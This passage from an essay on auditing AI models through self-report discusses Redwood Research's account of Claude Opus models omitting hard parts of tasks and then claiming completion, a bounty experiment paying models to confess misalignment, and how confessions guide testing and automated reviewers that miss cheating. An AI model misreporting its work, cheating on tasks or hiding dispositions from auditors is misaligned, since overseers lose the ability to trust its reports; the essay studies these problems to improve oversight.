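Redwood Research published a much less favourable essay on Claude models in the same month as the risk update. It covers the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so it doesn't directly rebut the Mythos assessment. According to the essay, both models were far more misaligned in use than Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing at release, would suggest. On large tasks that are hard to check, they often left out the difficult parts and then reported that they had finished.

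The author thinks several things explain the difference. Few people use the models in this way, and Anthropic may have relied too heavily on its own metrics and its employees' experience. Commercial incentives to understate problems might also contribute.

Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview, and the author doesn't think the problems with Opus reflect any. The two accounts differ over how well a company's tests and internal use represent what other people will see. This matters for self-report because Anthropic relies on internal use to reveal the narrow tendencies that an audit could miss. If outsiders with unusual tasks regularly meet behaviour the company rarely sees, internal use will miss some of those tendencies too.

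The essay's evidence comes mostly from one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, and the author suspected that the more noticeable problems might already be much rarer in Mythos. The essay is therefore weak evidence about Mythos Preview, but it is still a good reason not to treat internal use as a complete check.

The essay also reports that when its author asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Asking takes one line and can save hours of checking, but the model had its work in its context when it answered, as with OpenAI's confessions.

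### Paying for an admission

In a small 2025 experiment, researchers offered models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment, with a larger share for more important and convincing evidence. They reasoned that a misaligned model with little chance of escaping human control might prefer a reward for coming forward.

The researchers asked each model five times. Only two models, both from Google, reported any misalignment. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported once that users could prompt it to write biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed every time that it was misaligned. It mentioned that it makes things up and can write propaganda, and it described its wish for the bounty as a subtle form of scheming. GPT-4.1 also mentioned making things up, but said it knew of no misalignment. The models seem to have differed mainly in what they called misalignment. The researchers considered all the reports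 relatively minor.

A bounty tests whether incentives change what a model will disclose. If the Halden assistant has been hiding its habit, a reward might lead it to disclose the habit, but a reward can't help if the assistant has never formed a description of it. An unclaimed bounty therefore doesn't change the probability of unreportable dispositions.

The offer may also produce more false confessions, because it pays more for more alarming claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro's submission included this point.

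Gemini 2.0 Flash asked the researchers to spend its share on testing it for bias. They did, giving it sentences with a choice of endings, and it preferred the stereotyped ending to its opposite 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. The admission was still fairly generic, since many language models could truthfully say the same. But it gave the researchers something to test, and the result didn't depend on the model's word.

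### Questions as cheap leads

An interview that does little to clear a model can still help an auditor choose which models to test. Suppose its sensitivity is only 20%, with the same 10% prior and 5% false-confession rate. A denial lowers the probability that the model has the disposition from 10% to 8.6%, which adds very little to a safety case, but a confession raises it to 31%. Out of 1,000 models, 65 would confess and 20 of those confessions would be true. An auditor would therefore test about three confessing models for each one that has the disposition, compared with ten if she picked models at random.

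A vague confession can also make the tests much more efficient. Suppose the Halden assistant says that it takes less care for some customers but can't name them. The auditor can send the same coding task under several hundred customers' names and compare the results. If she sampled requests at random instead, she would need about 10,000 to expect one from Halden.

The form of the question also affects how well models predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would bring out more of a behaviour. These comparisons correlated with the models' actual behaviour at 0.22, compared with 0.04 for direct predictions from a description. The models may have relied mostly on general knowledge of AI assistants, but an auditor can still use the comparisons to decide where to test first.

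Leads can also help automated reviewers. Redwood Research's essay reports that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless their instructions told them to look for it and described the kind of cheating. A model's confession could supply that description, even if the model can't say when it cheats.

If the interview produces no leads, the auditor should still run every test she had planned. She can count the model's denial in the safety case only for kinds of disposition where someone has measured the interview's sensitivity on comparable models. No such measurement exists for an accidental trigger that no model organism resembles, so the denial should not change her estimate of the probability that the model has such a trigger.
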